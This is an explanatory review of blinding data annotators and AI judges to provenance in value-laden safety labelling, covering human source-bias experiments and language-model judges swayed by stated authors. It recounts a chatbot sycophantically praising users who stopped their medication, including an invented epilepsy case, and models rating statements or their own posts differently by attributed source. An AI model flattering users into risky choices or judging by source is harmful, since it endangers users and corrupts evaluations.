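# Should annotators know where a case came from when they make value judgments?

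## What does it mean to blind an annotator to provenance?

Data annotation means labeling text, images or recordings so that people can use them to train, test or investigate a computer system. An annotator is a person who follows written instructions to judge each item and assign it a label. An item may be a single reply, a whole conversation or a log of a software agent's actions. Some labels record simple facts, such as whether a reply is in French, and others record a judgment about whether it is harmful, unfair, deceptive or morally acceptable. Developers now also give this work to language models, and a model used this way is called an AI judge.

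An item's provenance is the record that usually comes with it, such as which model wrote it, how it was collected, what an earlier reader thought of it, and sometimes what happened next. Blinding means withholding selected parts of that record from the annotator. Medical researchers have long hidden from doctors which patients got the drug, and the same reason applies to annotation, since a person who knows where something came from may judge its origin instead of the thing itself. Choosing what to hide is harder in annotation than in medicine, because some of the facts about an item's provenance may be relevant to the judgment.

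### Where labels go

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, divide annotation into four stages, drawing on 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers from annotation teams. A team first designs the task, including choosing the data and writing the guidelines. It then recruits and trains annotators and collects their labels. Next it checks the quality of the labels, and finally it fixes them or adjudicates by deciding which label or labels to keep for each item. Provenance can influence the labels at any of these stages, through the sampling, what the annotator sees on screen, the decision about whose labels look unreliable, or the adjudication.

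Developers train models on the finished labels, so if annotators mark one kind of author harshly, the model may learn to do the same. Developers also test models against labels, and a biased test set can make one company's model look safer than its rival's. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) explains that "ground truth" in machine learning refers to the labels that developers assume to be correct for both training and testing. Staff also use labels in incident review, when they go back through logs to find out what a system did. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes how researchers label a sample by hand to check their scanners, the automated tools that search logs for a given behaviour. If those hand labels are biased, the team may end up trusting a scanner with the same bias.

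The log-analysis guide treats labels differently depending on whether their answers can be checked. A program or one careful person can check whether a tool call succeeded. For harmfulness, quality or tone, the guide calls for several human graders, because graders will often disagree and have biases. Judging harmfulness is value-laden because it depends on moral or social standards, and no measurement can settle who is right.

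Bias in such labels is hard to see. Teams mostly check their labels by measuring how much annotators agree, but Harvey and colleagues object that agreement is evidence of reliability (whether a measurement repeats), not validity (whether it is correct). Suppose every annotator sees the developer's name, dislikes the company and marks its replies one notch more severely. They will still agree with one another very well. Asking them again a month later won't expose the bias, since they will presumably still dislike the company. Comparing their answers with "gold" labels, the expert verdicts that teams use as a stand-in for truth, won't expose it either if the experts saw the name too. Disagreement isn't a reliable sign of bias, because honest people differ about harm anyway. To find the bias, a team needs labels from people who saw no name or a different one.

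### A reply about stopping a medicine

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update made the chatbot flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. One user told the chatbot about stopping their "meds" and going through a spiritual awakening, and it replied, "I am so proud of you" (CNN, 2025). OpenAI declined to comment when the BBC covered a case of this kind (Gerken, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode lists a more alarming message, from a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. The chatbot praised that user too. The danger in the message about radio signals is obvious, but the one about a spiritual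 awakening gives a reader much less information, since it names neither the medicine nor the illness.

In an invented case, a woman tells a chatbot that she has stopped taking her tablets and feels clearer than she has in years. The chatbot replies that it is proud of her for listening to her body and suggests keeping a mood diary. It doesn't ask what the tablets were for or mention a doctor. An annotator must mark the reply "harmful", "borderline" or "acceptable". The record for this exchange has ten fields.

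| Field | Entry | Kind of provenance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Author of the reply | An AI system | Human or AI author |
| 2. Model | New version of a large company's main model | Model and developer |
| 3. User | Woman, 34, account in her own name | Author's identity |
| 4. User's earlier chats | She has epilepsy; the tablets prevent seizures | Author's identity and circumstances |
| 5. Collection | Live traffic, found by a search for talk of medicines | How the item was collected |
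| 6. Automatic flag | "Possible medical harm" | Earlier flags and labels |
| 7. First annotator | "Harmful" | Earlier flags and labels |
| 8. Setting | Wellness app for adults; its operator asked for an encouraging tone | Deployment setting |
| 9. Aftermath | Hospital admission after a seizure, eleven days later | Later outcome |
| 10. Test arm | The "warm" arm of a trial of two tones | Experimental condition |

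A conversation has two authors, so the record covers the user as well as the chatbot. The same words could also have been collected in other ways. In adversarial testing, somebody tries to provoke a bad reply, and in synthetic data, a language model plays the user. Only in live traffic is the user really a woman who has stopped her tablets. A team can disclose how conversations were collected and still hide the source of each one. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAFE-Teen* when they needed a language model to play teenagers in conversation with chatbots. Four clinicians compared two candidates for the role, knowing that the conversations were simulated but not which candidate had produced which.

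An experimental condition might be a warm tone or something more technical. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), the researchers pushed a model's internal activity in a chosen direction at different strengths, and two volunteers scored the replies without being told the strength. The later outcome is what happened to the user after the reply, which the chatbot could not have known at the time.

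The team designing an annotation task partly decides what counts as the item and what counts as provenance. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had annotators judge AI-generated images together with their text prompts. One prompt asked for red paint over a sleeping man, and an annotator commented, "Scary without knowing it is paint. Most would assume blood." Showing the prompt made it part of what people judged, whereas it would have been a fact about the picture's origin if the researchers had shown the picture alone. Teams face the same choice with conversations. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) gave an AI judge the last five exchanges as context and asked it to score only the final message. Under that design, the woman's epilepsy, which she mentioned in some earlier chat, belongs to the record rather than the item.

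### True, stated and believed source

The true source is whoever or whatever produced the item, the stated source is who or what the annotator is told produced it, and the believed source is who or what the annotator thinks produced it. In the medication case, the true source is a chatbot. If a careless record or an experimenter attributed the reply to a nurse, the stated source would be a nurse. An annotator who has read thousands of chatbot replies might still think a chatbot wrote it, and the believed source would then be a chatbot.

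A team can fully control only the stated source. It can delete a model's name, but the remaining text may contain source cues, which are any features that suggest its origin. Leakage occurs when hidden provenance reaches the annotator through the item or the procedure. *Evaluating search-enabled large language model interfaces for mpox public health consultation* replaced the names of six chatbots with "Model 1" to "Model 6" before two physicians and three nurses rated the answers. The paper acknowledges that a rater might still have inferred the chatbot from its style, structure or presentation of sources. Leakage can also affect AI judges. In *HUSH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots use sensitive facts from a user's past, the main AI judge gets a "condition-blind" prompt that omits the model's identity and the condition's name. The paper notes that the content may still reveal the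 condition. In a methods section, "blinded" nearly always describes only what the team withheld and doesn't establish whether the annotator guessed the source.

### Blind to what, and who is blind?

Blinding in a clinical trial nearly always means hiding which treatment was assigned. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance on reporting randomised trials, defines it as withholding that information from people in the trial whom it might influence. Annotation has no such default, so a description of annotators as blinded needs to specify what information was withheld.

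Blinding to source hides who or what wrote the item. For example, in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), two annotators saw the user's prompt, the reply and the scoring rubric, but not which model had replied or under which access condition.

Blinding annotators to hypothesis means hiding what the researchers expect to find. An annotator may not know who wrote each reply but still know that the team hopes the warm arm will do worse, which is enough to affect the scores if the annotator can recognize warmth in the writing. A study can easily blind annotators to source without blinding them to hypothesis. In *Evaluation of AI Chatbot Responses to a Standardized Patient Query*, a study of chatbot answers about a rare neurological disease, a neurologist who had helped design the study also rated the coded answers.

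Blinding annotators to other people's labels hides fields 6 and 7, the flag and the first verdict. Munir and colleagues describe a shift from annotators writing labels to annotators checking a machine's, and warn of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an existing suggestion. To guard against anchoring, *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) withheld every AI judge's label and rationale from its human annotators. In Mock and colleagues' study, three clinicians read each conversation without seeing one another's reviews, and each recorded a verdict before seeing the AI judge's.

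Blinding to outcome hides what happened afterwards, which in this case is the seizure. It matters most in incident review, where reviewers open a file only because something went wrong. A reviewer working from the incident queue can therefore infer a bad outcome from the assignment alone, even with field 9 deleted.

Each of these facts can be hidden from some people and not from others. The annotator is the obvious person to blind, but the adjudicator, who settles disagreements, can undo the annotators' blinding by resolving every hard case with the model's name in view. In the steering study, when the two annotators differed by three points or more on a ten-point scale, the reply went to one of the study's authors, who also worked without the model's identity, the condition or the automated score. An author knows what the study is about, so this was again blinding to source and condition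 but not to hypothesis. Analysts can be blinded too. The CONSORT guidance warns that analysts who know the groups may pick favourable time points or outcomes, or decide which patients to drop. An analyst of labels has similar freedom, for instance over which annotators to discard as careless.

Readers can't reliably tell from the phrase "double blind" who was blinded in a trial. According to the same guidance, a survey of researchers who had reported 200 trials as "double blind" found 18 different combinations of blinded groups. The guidance recommends stating who was blinded instead. Even an explicit statement can contain a contradiction. The neurological study lists one colleague among its seven blinded raters and, a few sentences later, as one of two team members who were not blinded because they prepared the answers.

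### Two opposed worries

One worry is that irrelevant facts bias labels. The company's name, the user's sex, the first annotator's verdict and the test arm don't change the reply, but any of them might push an annotator from "borderline" to "harmful" or back. On this view, most of the record is a potential source of bias, and the safe course is to strip it out.

The opposite worry is that missing facts make labels wrong. Stopping hay-fever tablets is usually harmless, while stopping epilepsy tablets abruptly can bring on seizures, but the exchange the annotator sees reads the same in both cases. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella give similar examples. A healthy adult can usually fast, lift heavy weights or try a home remedy without much danger, but the same advice could badly hurt someone with an ulcer, past surgery or an eating disorder. Harvey and colleagues call a label impossible when the data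 do not contain enough information to determine it. They distinguish this from subjectivity, where the label depends on the annotator's own values or beliefs. The two are easily confused in practice because both show up as disagreement. Three annotators who disagree about the tablets may have the same values but be guessing at different illnesses, and a fourth annotator would also have to guess.

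Both worries can apply to the same field. An annotator who knows about the hospital admission may condemn the reply in hindsight, and the admission also reveals that the tablets mattered. Deciding whether to hide the user's condition is harder still, and two research teams have treated it in opposite ways. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked 27 doctors how safe single chatbot replies were "from a mental health perspective". They hid the model, the AI judge's scores, and the psychiatric vulnerability, such as psychosis or mania, that they had written into the simulated user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how safe advice is for a particular person who acts on it, which they call user welfare safety, so they had an AI judge score each reply twice, once for a generic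 user and once with a profile of the user's circumstances.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the labels are answers to different questions. The doctors' ratings were used to check an AI judge that scored each exchange on its own, so ratings of the exchange alone are a fair comparison. Such ratings would be a poor basis for deciding whether the reply was safe for the simulated patient. Forensic laboratories face the same choice over what to tell an examiner, and they have a test of relevance that starts from the question the examiner has to answer. In the medication case, the question "Is this reply harmful?" is ambiguous, because it could mean harmful to any user who might receive those words or harmful to this one.

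## How far do source cues shift people's moral and safety labels?

Researchers can test whether a source cue biases people by showing everyone the same item, assigning the stated source at random, and comparing the labels. In this swap test, any difference beyond chance comes from the attribution, since the words don't change. A more common design hides the source from one group and tells another the true source. Researchers have used one or the other on advice, essays, short stories and social media posts. The results range from no detectable effect to shifts of more than thirty percentage points. Most participants were members of the public who signed up online.

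### Moral and personal advice

Moral advice comes closest to the value-laden judgments that annotators make. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, took twenty dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions. They paired Appiah's published answer to each dilemma with one from GPT-4, which they had given one of his replies to imitate. They randomly divided 642 paid participants from Prolific into three groups, and each person considered five dilemmas.

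One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather get advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the human 72.6% of the time. A second group read both answers with the true sources printed above them and picked Appiah's as more useful 53.2% of the time. A third group read the answers without sources and picked his 46.3% of the time.

The researchers acknowledge that a change in the question may explain part of the drop from 72.6% to 53.2%. People were first asked whom they would like to hear from, and later which text was more useful, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from people warming to AI once they saw what it could do. The more relevant comparison for annotation is between the two groups who read the same answers and got the same question. Hiding the sources moved about seven percentage points of the choices from Appiah to GPT-4. In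 a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between dilemmas, the odds of choosing GPT-4's answer were 1.38 times as high with the sources hidden (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.73, p = .005). The effect is probably real, but it could be anything from slight to moderate.

The ratings shifted similarly. On a seven-point scale, people rated Appiah's advice 0.28 points above GPT-4's when they could see the sources and 0.11 points below it when they couldn't, though the 0.11 difference could easily be chance. Because the human adviser was a newspaper's expert, the shift may reflect both distrust of AI and deference to a professional.

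In *Me vs. the machine?*, Osborne and Bailey (2025) compared ChatGPT with another online worker instead of an expert. They showed everyone the same dating advice from ChatGPT, but told half of the participants that ChatGPT had written it and the other half that another online worker had. Those told it came from ChatGPT rated the advice as less effective, with an average of 5.30 against 5.85. This is a Cohen's d of 0.45, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores (0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium). The effect was 0.30 for quality, 0.33 for willingness to recommend the advice and 0.59 for authenticity. The authenticity result is the hardest to call a bias, because someone might reasonably think that advice about love is less authentic when it comes from a machine. The study used ChatGPT's answer to a single dating scenario, so it can't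 show how much the effect varies between texts.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, used a hundred texts giving advice to a friend whose relationship was in trouble. People wrote half and GPT-4 wrote the other half, and the researchers picked the texts that earlier readers had found most human. They varied the stated source independently of the true one, so participants sometimes read human advice labelled as AI advice, or AI advice labelled as human. Each participant rated five texts on a five-point scale for overall quality and for three kinds of empathy: noticing the other person's feelings, sharing them, and wanting to help.

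In their first experiment, which analyzed data from 641 people, the stated source had no significant effect on any measure. The researchers suspected that many participants had missed the attribution, because 288 of the original 931 couldn't recall it afterwards. In the second experiment, with 500 people, they repeated the attribution on every page and added a picture of a person or a robot. The average quality rating was 3.91 for advice attributed to people and 3.60 for advice attributed to AI (d = 0.26, 99% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.42). Ratings for sharing the other person's feelings were 3.41 for people and 3.08 for AI. Ratings for the other two kinds of empathy differed in the same direction, but not significantly at the researchers' strict threshold of p < .01.

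Festor and colleagues conclude that evidence for a bias against AI is limited, but that conclusion seems a little too strong. Even in the first experiment, the average rating was lower under the AI attribution than under the human one in all eight comparisons (four ratings for each of two true sources). Those comparisons aren't independent, since the same people made all four ratings, but the pattern looks more like a small effect that the experiment was too noisy to establish than like no effect. Dropping the people who forgot the attribution also left groups of very unequal size, from 155 to 268, which may have undone some of the randomization. The study does show convincingly that the text mattered more than the attribution. In the second experiment, GPT-4's advice scored 4.05 for quality and human advice 3.46, regardless of who people believed wrote it. That gap is about twice as large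 as the one between the stated sources.

### Swapped attributions and a null result

Festor and colleagues had people judge texts one at a time. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, put a human text and an AI text side by side and found a much larger effect. Online workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk did three kinds of task, choosing the more readable of two paragraphs, the summary that better covered a news article, or the better argued of two essays. For each kind of task, separate groups saw no source labels, the correct labels, or swapped labels. The study collected 16,200 judgments in total.

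People chose the human text slightly less than half the time when no sources were shown (48.8% for readability, 45.0% for summaries and 48.9% for persuasion). When the true sources were shown, the figures rose by about 15 or 16 points, to 64.8%, 60.8% and 63.7%. (The "over 30%" in the paper's abstract is the relative increase.) When the sources were swapped, the figures fell to 31.6%, 23.5% and 31.6%. Moving the "AI Generated" label from the AI text to the human text therefore lowered the share of people choosing the same human passages by 32 to 37 points. Each figure is based on about 1,800 judgments, with a margin of error of roughly two points, so chance can't explain these shifts.

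A swing of that size doesn't mean that a third of safety labels would change, because nobody in the study judged harm or morality. The two texts in each pair were also about equally good, so even a weak preference for human writing could decide which one people chose. The no-source group is a slightly awkward baseline too, because Zhu and colleagues asked its members to guess which text was human before choosing.

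People show the same tendency when they judge answers to everyday questions. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content -- Until They Know It's AI* (Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people were given answers to popular questions, some from a language model and some from humans, and a random half of the participants were told where each answer came from. Overall, people preferred the model's answers, but the preference was significantly smaller among those who knew the source. As in the study of The Ethicist, every stated source was true, so the result is evidence about disclosure rather than false attribution.

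*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no significant effect of author labels on readers' ratings of short fiction. The researchers preregistered their predictions and analysis plan for this swap test and analyzed ratings from 254 people in the United States. Each person read one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A line above the story attributed it to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" or to Claude, while a third group saw no author line. The researchers averaged seven-point ratings of creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend. The average was 4.72 for stories attributed to Taylor, 4.52 for those attributed to Claude and 4.37 for those with no author line, differences that could easily arise by chance (p = .27).

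This null result conflicts with the other studies less than it seems to. The gap between the two attributions was 0.20 points. Given the published averages and spreads, that is a d of about 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.17 to 0.45. The interval includes both zero and the 0.26 that Festor and colleagues found for advice. Todasco and Cesare say their study had enough people to detect medium effects but not small ones. Still, if there were a small penalty for AI, the story with no author should have done better than Claude's, and it did worse.

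Readers noticed the attribution. They typically guessed that Taylor had spent 148 minutes on the story and that Claude had spent 6, although the text was identical. Those who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more, yet average enjoyment hardly differed between the attributions. It isn't obvious why, but perhaps only some people penalize AI. Participants with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend the story under Taylor's name than under Claude's, while those who thought well of AI showed no such difference (p = .006 for the interaction). If the same is true of annotators, attribution could substantially shift the judgments of those who dislike AI without detectably changing the average, and a team would see more disagreement rather than a bias.

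Whether people choose between two texts or rate one on its own may also matter. Subject matter alone doesn't seem to explain the null result, because *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports a clear effect on literary passages. When people chose between a human and an AI passage, they picked the AI passage 47.8% of the time under true attributions and 61.5% of the time when it was attributed to a human. Participants in Zhu and colleagues' study also made a choice, whereas Todasco and Cesare's readers rated a single story. None of these experiments compared the two formats using the same texts, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, source cues should distort labels more when annotators pick the better of two replies, which is how developers often collect training data, than when they score replies one by one. However, those annotators usually choose between two models' replies,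 and none of these experiments varied which company's model was named as the source.

### A tweet's dialect and its author's race

Studies of offensive language raise the opposite worry, that annotators make mistakes because they know too little about the author. This worry goes back to *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which studied tweets in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. In one widely used dataset, annotators had been more likely to mark a tweet offensive the more clearly it belonged to the dialect (a correlation of 0.42). A classifier trained on those labels picked up the bias. Among tweets that annotators hadn't marked offensive, it wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in the dialect, compared with 9.0% of those in English more typical of white Americans.

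To see whether annotators would judge differently if they knew more, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk with 1,351 tweets. A control group saw only the tweet. Another group also saw its likely dialect, as estimated by software, with instructions to think of dialect as a stand-in for the author's race. A further group got encouragement to consider the author's likely race directly. Five people in each group judged every tweet, answering "no", "maybe" or "yes" when asked whether it was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. These are the shares who answered "yes" for tweets in African American English:

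| What the annotators knew | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to me |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

With "maybe" counted as half a "yes", the average for "offensive to anyone" fell from 0.55 to 0.44 with either cue (p well below .001). For personal offense, only the race cue made a significant difference, lowering the average from 0.33 to 0.25.

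The experiment can't separate two explanations for the cue's effect. The usual one, which is plausible, is that people who don't speak the dialect mistook ordinary words for insults and the reminder corrected them. Sap and colleagues note that people may have softened their answers so as not to seem prejudiced, and about 75% of the workers who took part described themselves as white. The instructions changed along with the information, so some of the effect may come from being prompted to think about race. Nobody saw a tweet in African American English with a statement that its author was white, which would have shown whether people were understanding the words better or judging Black authors more leniently.

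A later survey, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), warns that telling annotators about an author's dialect or race can reinforce their biases instead of suppressing them. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) offers indirect support. The researchers asked 641 people of varied race and politics to rate fifteen posts, and ran a larger study with about 570 posts. More conservative participants, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic. The researchers didn't vary what participants were told about a post's source, so this shows only that annotators bring different attitudes to the same words. But a note about the author's race probably wouldn't affect all of them in the same way.

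The 2019 experiment still has a lot of influence for a single study of crowd workers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) relies on it as evidence that part of the problem lies in annotation, and cites no replication. Later researchers have mostly studied related questions about who is speaking and what came before.

### Who is speaking, and what came before

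Slurs are the clearest case in which the speaker matters, because some groups use words once aimed at them as terms of pride or friendship. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) had six gender-queer annotators label posts containing slurs for harm. They labeled each post twice, once assuming that its author belonged to the group the slur refers to and once assuming that the author was an outsider. Most of the criteria in their written definition of harm applied only to outsiders. For example, the definition counted using a slur pejoratively as harmful if an outsider did it. Annotators who changed a label when the author changed were therefore often just following the definition.

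Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people from the communities concerned to judge 100 posts for each of three slurs, aimed at Black people, LGBTQ people and women. The annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post if its author were a member of the group, and then if the author were not. For the slurs against Black and LGBTQ people, they tended to want fewer posts reported when the author was a member. The slur against women, which is now part of everyday speech, didn't follow that pattern.

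The annotators disagreed a great deal. Their answers about reporting had a Krippendorff's alpha between −0.06 and 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers also looked for features of a post that made people change their answer depending on who wrote it, but the sample was too small for any of those results to be statistically significant.

In both studies, annotators answered the same question twice in a row with only the author changed, so they knew they were comparing authors. This design is useful for learning how people think an author's identity should affect their answers, but poorly suited to testing whether a name or profile picture would sway them without their noticing. Testing that would require assigning the attribution at random and showing each version to a different group of people.

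Researchers who study conversational context have used separate groups of annotators, at least at first. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave two groups of crowd workers the same 250 comments from discussions among Wikipedia editors. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the discussion's title and the previous comment. A reply such as "Great argument!" sounds like praise on its own but sarcastic after an insult. The label changed for 13 comments (5.2%), of which nine became toxic in context and four stopped being toxic.

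*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) reports a larger follow-up, in which annotators saw the previous comment while rating 10,000 comments that had already been rated without context. Most scores didn't change, and where they did, context usually made the comment seem less toxic. The paper describes this as consistent with the 2020 study, even though the share of comments labelled toxic in that study rose with context, from 4.4% to 6.4%. The two studies used different material, and their designs also differed because the follow-up took its ratings without context from an earlier round of annotation. The safest conclusion is that seeing the previous comment changes the labels of a minority of comments, in a direction that depends on the conversation.

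Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, found that the direction of the shift also depends on whom a post is about. In their study, 828 people rated posts about eight groups, first without context and then inside a short conversation. With context, raters changed some posts about Muslims, Black people and women from harmless to toxic, while changes for the other five groups, including Asian and Jewish people, mostly went from toxic to harmless. A language model wrote a harmful and a harmless conversation for each post, so the size of the effect partly depends on how harmful the model made them. Raters also always saw the context second, so some of the change may come from seeing a post again.

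### Group allegiance

An annotator may also care about the side someone is on. In the best-known experiment on this, a legal study called *They Saw a Protest*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2012) showed 202 American adults the same video of a demonstration that the police had broken up, and asked them to decide, as jurors, whether the police had violated the demonstrators' rights. Half of them believed that the demonstrators were protesting against abortion outside a clinic. The other half believed that they were protesting outside a military recruitment center against "don't ask, don't tell", the rule that then barred openly gay people from serving.

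Jurors with opposing cultural values disagreed sharply about what the demonstrators had done, and their positions largely reversed when the demonstrators' cause changed. They disagreed about the verdict and also about what look like plain facts, such as whether the demonstrators had obstructed or threatened people trying to get past.

This is a problem for annotation guidelines that try to control bias by splitting a moral question into factual ones. A team might replace "Is this message harmful?" with "Does this message threaten anyone?", hoping annotators will agree about threats whatever they think of the speaker. But Kahan and colleagues' jurors disagreed about threats depending on their view of the cause. Their case was extreme, with an ambiguous video and two of the most divisive causes in American politics, and it's unclear how much allegiance would affect labels for a chatbot's reply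 about medicines. It could matter more for a reply about abortion, or when a user's profile reveals their politics.

In the experiments on AI authorship, most people who react to the attribution seem to react in the same direction, so a shift can show up in the average label. Allegiance instead pushes people in opposite directions, so a swap test that compared only the average label under each cause could find almost nothing, even if nearly every juror had changed their mind.

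### Knowledge of the outcome

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments in which undergraduates judged other people's decisions after learning how they turned out. In one case, a man with heart trouble could have an operation that would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but that killed 8% of the people who had it. His doctor decided to operate. Some students read that the operation succeeded, and others read that the patient died. The students judged the doctor's thinking to be better when the patient lived.

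A bad outcome is often evidence of a bad decision, since the doctor may have missed something that the description leaves out. Baron and Hershey addressed this by making sure the students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. The death was therefore not evidence about the quality of the choice, because a sensible gamble with an 8% risk will still go wrong 8% of the time. Students who were asked said they shouldn't take the outcome into account, but they did anyway, which suggests that telling annotators to ignore the outcome may not work.

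Professionals do the same. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the harm was temporary or permanent. The reviewers, who didn't know the study's purpose, rated the care in each case as appropriate, less than appropriate, or impossible to judge.

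The severity of the injury significantly affected the ratings in 15 of the 21 cases, even though both versions of each case described the same care. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. When they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one, it rose by 28 points. The study found these shifts without comparing bad outcomes to good ones, since all of the patients suffered some harm. A written case is never complete, though, and permanent damage may have made reviewers suspect an error that the record didn't mention.

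This experiment resembles AI incident review more closely than any of the other experiments on people. A reviewer who knows that the woman ended up in the hospital, and has to decide whether the chatbot was wrong to congratulate her on stopping her tablets, is in nearly the same position as the anesthesiologists. The effect was also several times larger than the seven-point difference between hidden and disclosed sources in the moral-advice study. The comparison is rough because the tasks were very different, but it gives a team some reason to worry more about the aftermath field than about the author field.

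### Lay readers and trained annotators

The experiments on AI authorship all used lay readers. Meincke and colleagues also had 17 experts, academics and clergy, rate advice in a pilot study, but never told them which advice was whose, so the pilot doesn't show how experts respond to a source. The crowd workers in the studies of tweets and Wikipedia comments are closer to real annotators, since many datasets come from the same marketplaces. But the 2019 experiment asked for people's own sense of what is offensive, and Chance and colleagues deliberately gave no training. The anesthesiologists had years of training in their field but no rubric, because the researchers wanted their personal judgment of reasonable practice. Only Dorn and colleagues' six annotators clearly worked from a detailed written definition of harm, and they were answering questions about imagined authors.

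No one seems to have tested this directly on AI safety labels. A direct test would randomly vary the stated author of chatbot replies and have trained annotators label them using the kind of rubric that developers use. A good rubric leaves less room for personal preference, which should shrink the effect. But the effect could also be stronger than in earlier studies, because annotators who see a model's name on every item for months are unlikely to forget it, while 14% of Todasco and Cesare's readers and 31% of those in Festor and colleagues' first experiment couldn't correctly recall the stated source a few minutes later.

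Even a modest effect could matter, because safety comparisons often depend on small differences. Suppose annotators find 10% of one model's replies harmful and 13% of another's. If knowing the developers' names moved the labels by about seven points, as much as knowing the adviser moved choices in the moral-advice study, the names alone could reverse the ranking.

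## Do AI judges react to a stated source as people do?

A stated source can reach an AI judge only through the prompt, the text that a team's software assembles around an item and sends to the model. Sometimes a team puts the source there on purpose. *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, added the line "Source of the following answer: Artificial Intelligence-Generated" above a health answer. The source can also get in by accident. A file name may include the name of the model that wrote the reply, or the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every item) may mention that the team is testing its new release.

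Hiding a source from an AI judge is easy and usually means deleting a line or renaming a file. Testing whether the source matters is also easy, because a model normally keeps nothing from one prompt to the next. A team can send it the same reply under ten different names, whereas with people it would need a separate group for each name. AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed*, a press release about one of these experiments, recommends leaving phrases about the source out of the prompt. It also recommends running the same question with and without such a phrase to see whether the answer changes.

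Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, found that GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 answered differently depending on the order of the options and the arbitrary names attached to them. Telling the models that the order and names were random didn't help. These are old models, but the result is a reason to shuffle placeholder names like "Model A" and "Model B" between prompts instead of asking the judge to ignore them.

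### Nationalities and model names

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models rate the same statement differently when its stated source changes. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 social, political and health topics, for a total of 4,800. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements ten times, once with no source and once under each of nine stated sources (a person, a person from France, China or the United States, a language model, or one of the four models by name). This produced 192,000 ratings.

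When no source was given, the models mostly agreed with the statements and with one another, and average agreement was above 90%. Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement the most. Across all topics, Deepseek's agreement fell by 6.2 percentage points compared with no source, the largest drop of the four models. On international politics, Deepseek's agreement fell by 24.4 points, Grok's by 14.2 and o3-mini's by 2.6, while Mistral's drop of 4.5 wasn't statistically significant. Attributing a statement to a language model had very little effect, lowering agreement by less than one point in three of the models and raising it by 0.6 points in o3-mini.

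Germani and Spitale suggest that the models rate how well a statement fits the views expected of someone from the stated country. Deepseek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should accept the One-China Principle. Hostility to China is an unlikely explanation, since Deepseek is a Chinese model. Similarly, Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favor of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author became "a person from the USA". A few examples can't establish the cause, and the researchers also consider that training may have taught models to repeat official positions. But if the first explanation is right, the attribution led the models to rate whether the statement suited its author instead of whether it was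 right.

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write a short blog post for ten titles. The models then voted for the best post under each title, with the writers' names hidden, shown correctly or swapped. Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time without names, 11% when they carried its own name and 51% when they carried Claude's. Claude chose its own posts 47% of the time without names, 60% under its own name and 18% under Gemini's.

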